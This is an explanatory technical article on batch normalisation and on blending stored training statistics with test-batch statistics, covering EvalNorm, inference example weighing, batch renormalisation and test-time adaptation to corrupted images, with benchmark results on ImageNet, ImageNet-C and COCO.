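# Blending training-time and test-time normalisation statistics for robustness to distribution shift

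## What batch normalisation stores and what blending changes

Batch normalisation is a step inside many neural networks, especially those that classify images. It rescales the network's internal signals to a standard range, using the mean and variance of each signal. A trained network stores means and variances collected from its training images. These stored values fit badly when new images differ from the training images, for example because they were taken in fog or with a different camera. Researchers call such a difference between training data and the data a network is used on a *distribution shift*.

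Two remedies change only the network's normalisation statistics. One replaces the stored statistics with new ones measured on the test images. The other takes a weighted average of the stored and new statistics, which requires choosing how much weight to give each. Both belong to *test-time adaptation*, a family of methods that adjust a trained model with unlabelled test data while it is making predictions.

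### Inside a batch-normalisation layer

The method comes from Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015). An image network passes each picture through a stack of layers, and each convolutional layer produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Networks train on small groups of images, or batches. For each channel, the batch-normalisation layer takes every activation at every position in every image of the batch and computes their mean μ and variance σ². A batch of m images with grids of p by q positions therefore supplies m·p·q numbers per channel. The layer then standardises each activation x:

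x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. The layer then multiplies x̂ by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, giving y = γx̂ + β. These parameters let training undo the standardisation wherever it does harm. Blending changes only μ and σ², so γ and β keep their trained values.

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation to stop the inputs of each layer from drifting while the layers below it learned. With batch normalisation, a higher learning rate and some other changes to training, their image classifier reached 72.2% accuracy in 2.1 million steps, where the original needed 31 million. Why batch normalisation helps so much is less settled, and Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, point to later work that credits a smoother optimisation problem rather than reduced drift.

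During training, the layer uses the current batch's statistics for two reasons. Recomputing them over the whole training set after every update would take too much computation, and the statistics have to be part of the gradient calculation. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed them outside it, the model diverged. In their example, subtracting the mean cancels each increase in a bias term, so the loss never changes and the bias grows without limit.

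In use, the label for a picture should depend on that picture alone, not on the rest of its batch, so the layer switches to fixed values. Ioffe and Szegedy obtained them by averaging the means and variances of many training batches, with a small correction to the variance. That takes an extra pass over the data, and *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes the usual shortcut, a running average. After each training batch, the layer mixes a small share of that batch's statistics into the stored values, so older batches gradually fade out. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) shows that running averages can misestimate the true values and make validation results unstable. The stored mean and variance, here called the *training statistics*, are therefore approximate even before any shift occurs.

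### Why the stored values stop fitting

Suppose one channel responds to sharp edges. Fog softens edges, so the channel's activations become weaker and vary less. The layer still subtracts the old, higher mean and divides by the old, larger standard deviation, so its outputs fall in a narrow band below zero, whereas every later layer learned its weights on signals with mean zero and variance one. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that much of the damage from degraded images comes from this kind of mismatch. Their evidence is that the distance between the statistics of clean and corrupted images, averaged over a network's layers, tracked the network's error rate.

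Ioffe and Szegedy asked in their conclusion whether recomputing the means and variances might be enough to adapt a network to new data. *Full replacement* recomputes them from the batch being classified, giving the *test-batch statistics*, and ignores the training statistics. Other names for it are prediction-time, test-time and transductive batch normalisation. Schneider and colleagues report large gains from it on corrupted photographs. However, it needs a reasonably large batch, because a few images give a noisy estimate. It also makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, and Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in an attack described in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*.

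Another limit of both full replacement and blending is that they can only correct a shift that changes the mean or variance. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. In that network, full replacement recovers the original signals exactly if the corruption only scales and shifts each of them, but leaves an error if it changes them in any other way.

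### One weight, several notations

Blending puts the layer somewhere between its two extremes. Let w be the *training weight*, the share given to the training statistics. The blended mean is then

μ_blend = w·μ_train + (1 − w)·μ_test

With w = 1 this is standard inference, and with w = 0 it is full replacement. Schneider and colleagues set w through a *pseudo-sample size* N, which treats the training statistics as if they came from N test images. For a batch of n images, w = N/(N + n), so the training statistics count for less as the batch grows and its own statistics become more reliable. If N is 16, w is about 0.94 for a single test image, 0.5 for a batch of 16, and less than 0.01 for a batch of 2,000.

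Other groups arrived at the same average while working on different problems. Summers and Dinneen call their version inference example weighing. Singh and Shrivastava (2019), in *EvalNorm*, wanted to improve networks trained on very small batches. Both pairs classify one image at a time, so their test batch is a single image, and they compute each channel's mean and variance over the positions in that channel. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate weight for every channel. Wu and colleagues use a fixed blend to weaken their own attack.

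| Work | Symbol in the paper | Training weight w | Blended variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | N, with batch size n | N/(N + n) | plain average |
| Wu and colleagues | τ | τ | plain average |
| Singh and Shrivastava (EvalNorm) | α̂ for the mean, β̂ for the variance | 1 − α̂ and 1 − β̂ | with cross term |
| Summers and Dinneen (inference example weighing) | α | 1 − α | with cross term |
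| Lim and colleagues (TTN) | α, one per channel | 1 − α | with cross term |

The symbols are easy to misread because α is the share of the test data and τ is the share of the training data. One sentence in Wu and colleagues' paper reverses the two ends of the τ scale, but their formula and results both fit w = τ. The name TTN is also ambiguous, since Mehrbod and colleagues use the same name for full replacement.

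### Two ways to blend a variance

For the mean there is only one sensible average. For the variance there are two, and the papers divide over them. Schneider and colleagues and Wu and colleagues take the plain average:

σ²_blend = w·σ²_train + (1 − w)·σ²_test

The alternative starts from an imaginary pool. Put training activations and test activations together in proportions w and 1 − w, and ask for the variance of the whole pool. A variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squares in the pool is

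w(σ²_train + μ²_train) + (1 − w)(σ²_test + μ²_test)

Subtract the square of μ_blend. The terms in μ² then collapse to w(1 − w)(μ_test − μ_train)², which leaves

σ²_blend = w·σ²_train + (1 − w)·σ²_test + w(1 − w)(μ_test − μ_train)²

The last term in the blended variance, the *cross term*, adds the spread that comes from the distance between the two means. Singh and Shrivastava write this term out, as do Lim and colleagues. Summers and Dinneen average the squares and subtract the squared mean, which gives the same result.

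Suppose a channel has μ_train = 0 and μ_test = 2, both variances are 1, and w = 0.5. The plain average and the pooled form both give a blended mean of 1, but the plain average gives a variance of 1 and the pooled form gives 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Ignoring ε, an activation of 2, which is typical of the test images, becomes (2 − 1)/1 = 1.00 with the plain average and (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.71 with the pooled form. Standard inference would leave it at 2.00, and full replacement would move it to 0.00.

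So the cross term brings this activation nearer to zero, but it also reduces the spread of the normalised test activations. In the example, their variance is 1 with the plain form and only 0.5 with the pooled form. The term is zero at w = 0 and w = 1 and largest at w = 0.5, where it adds a quarter of the squared distance between the means to the variance. It hardly matters for a mild shift, but under a severe one, two methods with the same w can pass quite different signals to the next layer. The differences carry on through later layers, because each measures its test-batch statistics on signals that earlier layers have already normalised with blended statistics.

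Which form is right depends on what the blend is for. Singh and Shrivastava want to reproduce the normalisation that the network experienced in training, when each image contributed to its own batch's statistics. A batch of B images splits into the image itself, with share 1/B, and the rest. The variance of the full batch then contains the cross term as a matter of arithmetic. (EvalNorm departs from the exact formula a little when it lets α̂ and β̂ differ, since the variance then belongs to a pool with a slightly different mean from the one the layer subtracts.)

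There is less reason to include the cross term when the goal is to estimate the variance of foggy photographs. The batch contains only foggy photographs, and averaging the two variances without the cross term treats them as two estimates of the same unknown number. But leaving it out does not fit the idea of a pseudo-sample size well. If one added N training images to a batch of n test images, the combined variance would include the cross term, which the formula in Schneider and colleagues omits.

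### The corrupted-image benchmarks

Most tests of these methods use CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are collections of corrupted test images. The first two are each built from 10,000 images, 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-C is built from 50,000 larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard set has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Researchers often reserve four more kinds for tuning, which is why some papers count 19.

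For ImageNet-C, papers often report the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. For each of the 15 kinds of corruption, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, not an error rate, and lower is better. Schneider and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7% for the standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2%.

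*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a fall in ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% on clean ImageNet to 18% on ImageNet-C. The 39.2% figure is higher because it covers all five severities, while the 18% matches what Maharana and colleagues give for severity 5 alone, the level most adaptation papers now use. Maharana and colleagues also warn against inferring much from such scores about deployment, where shifts are open-ended and often occur several at once.

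### Which networks can be blended

Blending requires a network that stores batch statistics, and many newer networks do not. Transformers, now common in vision research, mostly use layer normalisation. *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) explains that this method standardises across the neurons of a layer within each sample. It does not compute statistics across the batch, so it has no population values to estimate or store. Group normalisation also standardises within each sample, but over groups of channels. Blending therefore applies to batch-normalised networks, most of which are convolutional.

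Those networks also seem to need adaptation more. At severity 3 on ImageNet-C, Mehrbod and colleagues measured 41.6% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, 55.7% for one with group normalisation, and 60.0% for a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset. Training also differed between these models, so the normalisation layer may explain only part of the gap. Schneider and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with an mCE of 76.7% for batch normalisation and 72.4% for group normalisation.

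Researchers still often test adaptation methods on batch-normalised networks. Maharana and colleagues call adjusting batch-normalisation statistics the "cornerstone" of efficient test-time adaptation, and they mark 14 of the 34 methods in their comparison as tied to batch normalisation, two of them with qualifications. Their image-classification results still come mainly from convolutional networks, as does the main evaluation in Sreeram and colleagues. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, describe per-batch statistics as common practice.

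By contrast, Maharana and colleagues report that full replacement lowered a street-scene transformer's score from 56.7 to 55.3, which they attribute to layer normalisation. That cannot fully explain the drop, because full replacement would not have changed the score of a network without batch normalisation. Presumably some part of the model still used batch normalisation.

A batch-normalised network can also lose the option of blending if its software deletes the stored training statistics. TENT, a widely used method from 2021, replaces these statistics with those of the test batch and then tunes γ and β to make the predictions more confident. Blending remains possible at any weight w if the code bypasses the stored values without deleting them. Otherwise, w stays at 0 until someone reloads the original model.

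## Small training batches: EvalNorm and inference example weighing, 2019

The earliest work on blending stored statistics with those of a new image (Singh and Shrivastava, 2019; Summers and Dinneen, 2019) aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images rather than shifted ones, mainly for networks trained on small batches. These methods change only inference. *AutoDIAL* (2017) had already mixed statistics from two sources, but it did so during training, with a learned mixing factor, to help a network adapt from one collection of images to another.

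Limited memory is the usual reason for small batches. A GPU must store the intermediate activations for every image it is training on, and high-resolution images, such as those used in object detection or microscopy, may leave room for only one or two. Large training runs split their images across many GPUs and average the gradients, but each GPU normally computes normalisation statistics from only its own images. A network can therefore learn from 256 images per step while its layers normalise two at a time. Below, B is the number of images that a layer normalises together.

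### An image's share in its own statistics

During training with batches of B images, each image contributes 1/B of the values used to compute the mean and variance that normalise it, which is less than 1% in a batch of 128 and half in a batch of two. At inference, the layer uses the training statistics, to which the new image has contributed nothing. Singh and Shrivastava consider this missing contribution the main reason batch normalisation does badly with small batches. When they plotted the normalised activations of one channel in a small network, the training and inference distributions matched well with batches of 128 but were quite different with batches of two.

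Summers and Dinneen show the same discrepancy in the range of values a layer can output. If a layer normalises B numbers that are all zero except for one positive number a, their mean is a/B and their standard deviation is a√(B − 1)/B, so a becomes √(B − 1) regardless of its size. No other set of B numbers gives a more extreme value. After the learned scale γ and shift β, training outputs therefore lie between β − γ√(B − 1) and β + γ√(B − 1). Outputs at inference have no such limit, because an extreme activation no longer shifts the mean or inflates the variance.

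In a convolutional layer, B in this formula counts every position in every image. Summers and Dinneen checked the bound in a layer with 4 × 4 grids. With two images (32 values), the lowest possible output was −5.57 and the lowest they observed in training was −5.30. On test images, some outputs fell outside the training limits. Later layers then receive values that could not have occurred in training.

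Small batches also cause problems in training that no change at inference can fix. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) plots the statistics of one ResNet-50 layer during training, and those computed from two images fluctuated far more than those computed from 32. This noise slows learning and widens the gap between training and inference.

Wu and Johnson, in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, separated the two effects. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, computing every gradient from 1,024 images and varying B from 2 to 1,024. They then evaluated each network on validation images, first with stored statistics and then with statistics from random batches of size B. With batch statistics, the network trained at B = 2 lost less than 3 points of accuracy compared with one trained at a regular batch size. Most of the accuracy loss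 at B = 2 appeared only with stored statistics.

Some of that damage came from inaccurate running averages. In one network trained at B = 2, Wu and Johnson cut the error rate from 35.5% to 32.0% by recomputing the stored values after training, using larger batches. They put the further gain from switching to batch statistics at 6.5 points. (Recomputing is not always safe. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, warns that it can make a network generalise worse when the training batches are of moderate size.)

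A small mismatch can help. Wu and Johnson got their lowest validation errors with B between 32 and 128. At larger batch sizes, stored statistics did better than batch statistics, and they attribute this to the mismatch acting as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. The aim is therefore to remove the large mismatch at B = 2 or 4, and there is little to gain at B = 32.

### How EvalNorm sets its weights

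EvalNorm needs only the image itself and the stored values, so an image's predicted label does not depend on the rest of a test batch. It uses the split described in the previous section, in which the statistics of a training batch are exactly a pooled blend, cross term included, of the image's own mean and variance, with share 1/B, and those of the other B − 1 images. At inference the other images are missing, so EvalNorm replaces their statistics with the training statistics, while standard inference replaces those of the whole batch, including the image. The difference is negligible at B = 128, where the image's share is close to zero.

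Singh and Shrivastava then let the image's share vary instead of fixing it at 1/B. Each layer gets two shares, α̂ for the mean and β̂ for the variance, because two separate values worked slightly better than one. To find them, the method normalises each training image twice, once with the real batch statistics and once with the blend. It then adjusts α̂ and β̂ to reduce the total absolute difference between the two results. For an image with activations x_i, in a batch with mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B, that difference is

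‖ (x_i − μ_B)/σ_B − (x_i − μ_blend)/σ_blend ‖₁

This calculation needs no labels. It also blocks gradients from reaching the network's own parameters, so EvalNorm does not change how the network learns. One can therefore fit the shares during normal training, or with an extra pass over the data if the network is already trained. The fitted shares differed between layers but, like 1/B, were larger for smaller batches.

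### Why 1/B is too large a share

A simpler method would be to set both shares to 1/B without fitting anything. On CIFAR-100 this did worse than 1/B², a rule Singh and Shrivastava found by trying a few candidates. A share of 1/B² corresponds to a training weight w of 0.75 at B = 2, 0.94 at B = 4 and 0.999 at B = 32.

Their explanation is that the statistics of the other images in a small batch vary a great deal, while a running average has none of this variation. Accounting for this variation would require higher moments, which are unreliable in small batches, or strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed.

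Losing this variation could make 1/B too large, as a small example shows. Suppose that B = 2, that a channel has a variance of 1 within each image, and that the means of different images also have a variance of 1. In training, normalisation gives the activations of every batch a variance of 1. The stored variance averages 1.5, because a pair of images captures on average only half of the variance between images.

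- Standard inference gives the image no share. Test activations have a variance of 2 around the stored mean, and 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the outputs spread too widely.
- With a share of 1/2, the layer removes half of each image's deviation from the stored mean. The remaining variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the blended variance averages 1.5, so the ratio is 0.83 and the outputs are too narrow.
- With a share of 1/4, both quantities are 1.5625 and the ratio is 1.

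In training, the random companion image would have added variation back. A fixed average adds none, so a share of 1/2 overcorrects. This calculation is a rough guide because it compares averages and looks at only one layer. It also does not derive the 1/B² rule, since it gives 1/(2B), which equals 1/B² only at B = 2.

### Gains on ImageNet and in object detection

Singh and Shrivastava trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using eight GPUs, with 2 to 32 images per GPU. The table gives accuracy in percent. Group normalisation, from the previous section, computes statistics within each image. Batch renormalisation changes how the network trains.

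| Method | B = 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages (standard inference) | 75.98 | 75.26 | 73.68 | 71.40 | 64.80 |
| EvalNorm, fitted during training | 76.20 | 75.89 | 74.87 | 73.49 | 70.98 |
| EvalNorm, fitted afterwards | 76.18 | 75.85 | 74.92 | 73.48 | 71.03 |
| Share of 1/B² | 76.28 | 75.77 | 74.52 | 73.17 | 70.12 |
| Batch renormalisation | 76.04 | 75.78 | 74.21 | 73.33 | 70.87 |
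| Group normalisation | 75.87 | 75.73 | 75.75 | 75.61 | 74.78 |

EvalNorm gains 6.18 points at B = 2 and 0.22 at B = 32. (The paper's text gives the gain at B = 2 as "more than 8 points", but its table and abstract both give 6.18.) The 1/B² rule gains 5.32 points at B = 2 without any fitting, which makes it attractive for a network someone else trained, if the training batch size is known.

The top four rows are the fairest comparison, because EvalNorm changes only the normalisation at inference. Columns are harder to compare because the number of images per gradient fell from 256 to 16 along with B, so normalisation is not the only cause of the decline from left to right. Singh and Shrivastava avoided this problem on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by computing every gradient from 128 images and changing only B. EvalNorm again had lower error than running averages at B = 2 and B = 4, and the methods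 were comparable at B = 64 and B = 128. On CIFAR-100, at B = 4 and B = 8, it also helped networks with up to 254 layers and networks up to eight times as wide.

Group normalisation still outperforms EvalNorm at small batch sizes, by 3.8 points at B = 2. It avoids noisy batch statistics during training, whereas EvalNorm can only make corrections afterwards. But group normalisation requires a new network. Singh and Shrivastava also did not test running averages recomputed after training, which Wu and Johnson later found improved results by 3.5 points at B = 2. Some of EvalNorm's gain may therefore come from compensating for poor stored values.

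Object detection was the more practical test, since detectors usually train on a few large images at a time. Singh and Shrivastava used COCO, a photograph dataset with 80 object classes, and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and places boxes more accurately around them. Each cell gives the score with running averages, then with EvalNorm.

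| Initial weights | Stored statistics during training | 8 images per batch | 2 images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | start afresh, then update | 25.2 → 25.2 | 22.0 → 23.5 |
| From ImageNet | start afresh, then update | 30.4 → 30.7 | 27.6 → 29.6 |
| From ImageNet | keep ImageNet values | 27.5 → 30.2 | 28.2 → 30.5 |
| From ImageNet | start from ImageNet values, then update | 31.7 → 31.9 | 24.8 → 30.2 |

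The largest gain, 5.4 points, is in the last row, with two images per batch. Practitioners generally avoided this setting because it performed badly, and kept the ImageNet values. On a more lenient score, which accepts any box that overlaps the object by at least half, the gain in that row was 7.0 points.

In the third row, unlike the others, EvalNorm gains 2.7 points even with eight images. Singh and Shrivastava point to "stale" features, meaning that the stored values date from before the network learned to detect objects. The blend seems both to restore the image's missing share and to correct statistics that no longer fit the data, much as it would under distribution shift.

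### Inference example weighing

Summers and Dinneen's method is simpler. It forms the same pooled blend, using average squared activations, but applies a single share α to the whole network, chosen by trying several values on validation images and keeping the best.

On ImageNet, the best α raised the accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, by up to 0.6 points and cut its loss by a relative 4.7%. Summers and Dinneen measured these gains on the same validation images they used to choose α, which may slightly overstate them, though tuning a single number on 50,000 images cannot overfit by much. A small α brought most of the benefit, and performance declined smoothly as α increased further. NASNet-A had the largest best α of the three networks they tried. It needs the most memory, so it had the smallest training batches.

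They also combined the method with ghost batch normalisation, which splits a training batch into smaller groups and normalises each one separately. The extra noise regularises the network. Ghost batch normalisation alone improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Blending at inference improved it further, with larger gains for smaller groups, as expected if the benefit comes from restoring the image's share of the normalisation statistics.

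Like Singh and Shrivastava, they found that 1/B was not the best choice. They suggest that α also compensates for other differences between training and inference, such as the usual practice of training networks on randomly cropped and altered pictures but testing them on unaltered ones. Their follow-up gives this idea little support. When they recomputed the running averages on unaltered training images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about half a point, although the loss on test images improved slightly. The best α for accuracy also sometimes differed greatly from the best α for loss, so the choice of α depends on which measure it is tuned for.

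Summers and Dinneen's oddest result concerns networks with group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image both in training and at inference, so the image's own contribution is never missing. Yet adding a very small amount of running-average statistics improved accuracy on Caltech-256 and reduced the loss on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They call this "extremely surprising" and suggest that the altered training pictures may explain it here too. A gain on a validation set therefore does not prove that blending has repaired a mismatch in batch statistics.

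The main practical difference from EvalNorm is the fitting objective. EvalNorm fits its shares to reproduce training activations, without using accuracy. Summers and Dinneen optimise accuracy or loss directly, which requires labelled validation images but lets α compensate for any discrepancy it can help with.

### Changing training instead of inference

Both 2019 methods make inference more like training. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, had already done the reverse. That paper also points out that each example helps to set the variance that normalises it, so the problem was familiar before EvalNorm. Ioffe's method rests on an identity. If μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation, then

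(x − μ)/σ = r·(x − μ_B)/σ_B + d, where r = σ_B/σ and d = (μ_B − μ)/σ

In training, the layer normalises with batch statistics and then applies r and d. The output is the same as if the layer had normalised with the running averages, so training and inference agree. When computing gradients, the method treats r and d as constants but still differentiates through μ_B and σ_B. This prevents the runaway growth that occurs when a network normalises with running averages during training.

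Ioffe introduced the correction gradually because loosening the limit on r too early could cause sudden jumps in the loss. He used plain batch normalisation for the first 5,000 steps, then slowly widened the limits on r and d.

With groups of four images, batch renormalisation raised the ImageNet accuracy of Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, from 74.2% to 76.5% in fewer training steps. With groups of 32 it made almost no difference (78.5%, against 78.3% without it), so it recovers only part of the accuracy lost to small batches. It also requires training from scratch and adds several settings to tune. In Singh and Shrivastava's table it scores slightly below EvalNorm at B = 2 and B = 4, so there is little reason to retrain an existing classifier to use it.

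A milder change to training is to switch to fixed statistics near the end. Wu and Johnson trained networks normally for 80 epochs (passes through the data) and then froze the stored values for the last 20. With B = 2 the error rate was 25.2%, about as good as using batch statistics at inference.

Batch renormalisation has a clearer advantage when the images in a training batch are related. Ioffe built batches of 32 from 16 labels with two images each. Plain batch normalisation reached only 67% accuracy, because the network had learned to classify images that come in pairs. Batch renormalisation reached 78.5%, the same as with random batches. Summers and Dinneen tried a more extreme version on CIFAR-100, with only four classes in each batch of 128. Standard inference reached 40.1%, blending raised this to 62.2% without retraining, and batch renormalisation reached 69.0%. Blending reached between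 70.9% and 72.2% in networks trained with ghost batches of 32 images or fewer.

### Other things a network learns from its batch

The paired images suggest another cause besides the missing share. A network can learn to use information about the rest of its batch, and it loses that information when it switches to stored statistics.

Wu and Johnson found a realistic case in Mask R-CNN, another detector, whose second stage normalises hundreds of regions together. When all the regions on a GPU came from one picture, average precision was 30.7 with stored statistics and 41.5 with batch statistics. Shuffling the regions between GPUs during training raised the score with stored statistics to 41.7. The gap arose because regions from the same picture carried information about one another. Batch size alone cannot explain the gap, since each batch held hundreds of regions.

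Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, call the usual explanation for small-batch losses, including Singh and Shrivastava's, incomplete. They gave a one-dimensional convolutional network a sequence of 250 random numbers and trained it to output each number's position. Each output could draw on inputs at most 64 places away, so outputs in the middle received only noise. A network without normalisation inevitably failed there. With batch normalisation and batches of four sequences, the network largely succeeded, because distant positions could influence one another through the shared mean and variance. It lost this ability when it switched to stored statistics.

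It is a toy task, and Pfrommer and colleagues do not measure how much of an image classifier's loss comes from this side channel. If the effect matters in image classifiers, EvalNorm may work partly for a reason its inventors did not have in mind. Letting an image contribute to its own normalisation statistics would partly restore the channel between distant parts of the image.

### The mismatch in recent work

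Small training batches remain a problem for batch normalisation. In *Geometry, Not Statistics*, Zaied (2026) reduced the training batch of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 512 images to one. Accuracy with batch normalisation fell sharply at the small sizes, while a version without normalisation layers remained trainable at every batch size.

The choice of statistics can also matter when batches are not small. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied C51, a program that learns to play Atari games using targets from a periodically updated copy of its network. Stored statistics go out of date because both the network and the game situations it encounters keep changing. When the copy used stored statistics, performance over the course of training was 48% of that of a version without normalisation, compared with 154% when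 it used batch statistics. Making the stored statistics follow recent data more quickly gave results in between, which improved steadily as the statistics were updated faster.

Microscopy gives a closer parallel to the 2019 work. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025) trained 3D networks to label the parts of biological samples. The volumes are too large for a GPU, so the networks process them in tiles, and in these experiments each training batch held one tile. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. For cell boundaries in tumour organoids (small lab-grown tissue samples), the score was 0.49 with stored statistics and 0.75 with the tile's own statistics. The same network produced both scores on the same images, so overfitting cannot explain the difference.

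Stored statistics worked better than the tile's own for the material between the cells, which covers areas larger than a tile. The score was 0.82 with stored statistics and 0.61 without them. A tile filled with one kind of material gives little information about the range of values in the whole volume. Using each tile's own statistics also left visible seams, because the same tissue was normalised differently in neighbouring tiles.

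Buglakova and colleagues recommend batch renormalisation, which scored 0.73 on the boundaries and 0.85 on the material between cells, with no seams. They did not test blending. The 1/B² rule would not help, since at B = 1 it discards the stored statistics. A fitted blend might improve the boundaries, but as long as each tile is normalised partly with its own statistics, predictions for the same piece of tissue can still differ between overlapping tiles.

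## Corrupted photographs: training statistics as a prior, 2020

In 2020, three groups applied new normalisation statistics to corrupted photographs. Two replaced the training statistics entirely: Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, and Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Schneider and colleagues did the same for large batches, but for small ones they blended in the training statistics as a *prior*, a starting estimate that is weighted as if it came from N images and then corrected using the test batch.

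Nado and colleagues acknowledge that a 2016 method, AdaBN, had already used full replacement when moving a network from one collection of images to another. AdaBN recomputed the statistics over the whole new collection, or as a running average over it. The 2020 papers showed how much full replacement helps with corrupted images and how few such images it needs.

### Full replacement on ImageNet-C

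Researchers had normally tested networks on ImageNet-C one image at a time, with no chance to adapt. Schneider and colleagues argue that this underestimates how robust a network could be in practice, since a car in a sandstorm or a hospital with a new scanner gets many images degraded in the same way. Nado and colleagues point out that large systems already group images into batches to use their processors efficiently, which leaves a short time, often only milliseconds, to examine a batch before its predictions are due. A mean and a variance can be computed in that time, though the network can't be retrained.

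For each kind of corruption and each severity, Schneider and colleagues split the 50,000 images into batches of n, so all the images in a batch had the same degradation. When they computed the statistics from all 50,000 images, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2% and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The same network gets about 76% on clean ImageNet, so the new statistics recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions.

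Across 25 standard networks, full replacement with batches of 2,000 usually lowered the mCE by about 10 points. It also helped networks trained specifically for robustness. The mCE of a network trained with AugMix, which uses mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, fell from 65.3% to 51.0%. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a second technique, DeepAugment, it fell from 53.6% to 45.4%, a record for that architecture at the time.

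Nado and colleagues reached 60.28% with batches of 100. They trained their own ResNet-50 and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption instead of the standard 15, so the difference from 62.2% means little. Batches larger than about 100 improved results only marginally.

The network apparently does not need statistics from the very images it is classifying. Benz and colleagues drew 32 random images for each corruption and severity, measured the statistics once, and used them for the whole set. This alone brought ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 64.9%. Nado and colleagues reused the statistics of the first batch of each corruption for all later batches, with only a marginal loss. Frozen statistics also stop one image's prediction from depending on the rest of its batch, but someone has to collect a suitable reference batch first and notice when the conditions change.

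Benz and colleagues explain this by separating the style of an image from its content. In one ResNet-50 layer, batches of different clean images had very similar means and variances, while clean and noisy batches differed much more. The statistics mostly reflect what the images in a batch have in common, such as noise, and depend little on which objects they show.

Using the new statistics in every layer matters. When Nado and colleagues replaced them only in the last batch-normalisation layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, the results were worse than with no replacement. The corruption had already distorted the signals in every earlier layer, and correcting the last one could not undo that.

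### Counting the training statistics as N images

Without a prior, ResNet-50 needed batches of about 8 images to match its unadapted score. With smaller batches, the noise in the new statistics did more harm than the corruption. The pseudo-sample size N, which sets w = N/(N + n), is meant for these small batches. A NeurIPS reviewer of Schneider and colleagues' paper identified the dependence of w on the number of images as the new part of the method.

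Schneider and colleagues chose N by trying the powers of two from 1 to 1,024 on the four reserved kinds of corruption (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation changes and spatter). They kept the value with the lowest mCE and used it for every layer and all 15 standard kinds of corruption. Choosing N this way requires labelled corrupted images, but their corruption need not match the corruption found in use.

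With N = 16, a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%. With batches of 8, mCE fell to 65.0%, most of the way to the 62.2% obtained from all 50,000 images. The table gives the mCE on the standard corruptions for several batch sizes, with the best N for each and the training weight it implies.

| Batch size n | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | Best N | w at best N |
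|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 32 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 128 | 0.67 |

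With small batches, setting N too low is much worse than setting it too high. If N is too large, the network drifts back towards its unadapted 76.7%, but with one image and N = 1, which is an equal blend, ResNet-50 makes more errors than AlexNet. With any N from 8 to 128, the adapted network beats the unadapted one at every batch size in the table, which fits the paper's advice to choose N in that range for batches of fewer than 32 images. With 100 or more images, Schneider and colleagues suggest trying full replacement first, because it is simpler and has nothing to tune.

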